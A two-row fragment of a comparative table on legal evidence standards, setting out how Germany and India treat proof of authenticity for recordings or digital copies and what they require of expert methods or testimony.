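| Germany | Enough to convince the judge, with no separate threshold | A suitable method that meets scientific standards |
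| India | A certificate with a hash for most copies, and strict proof for recorded speech | A skilled expert who gives the judge criteria for testing the conclusion |
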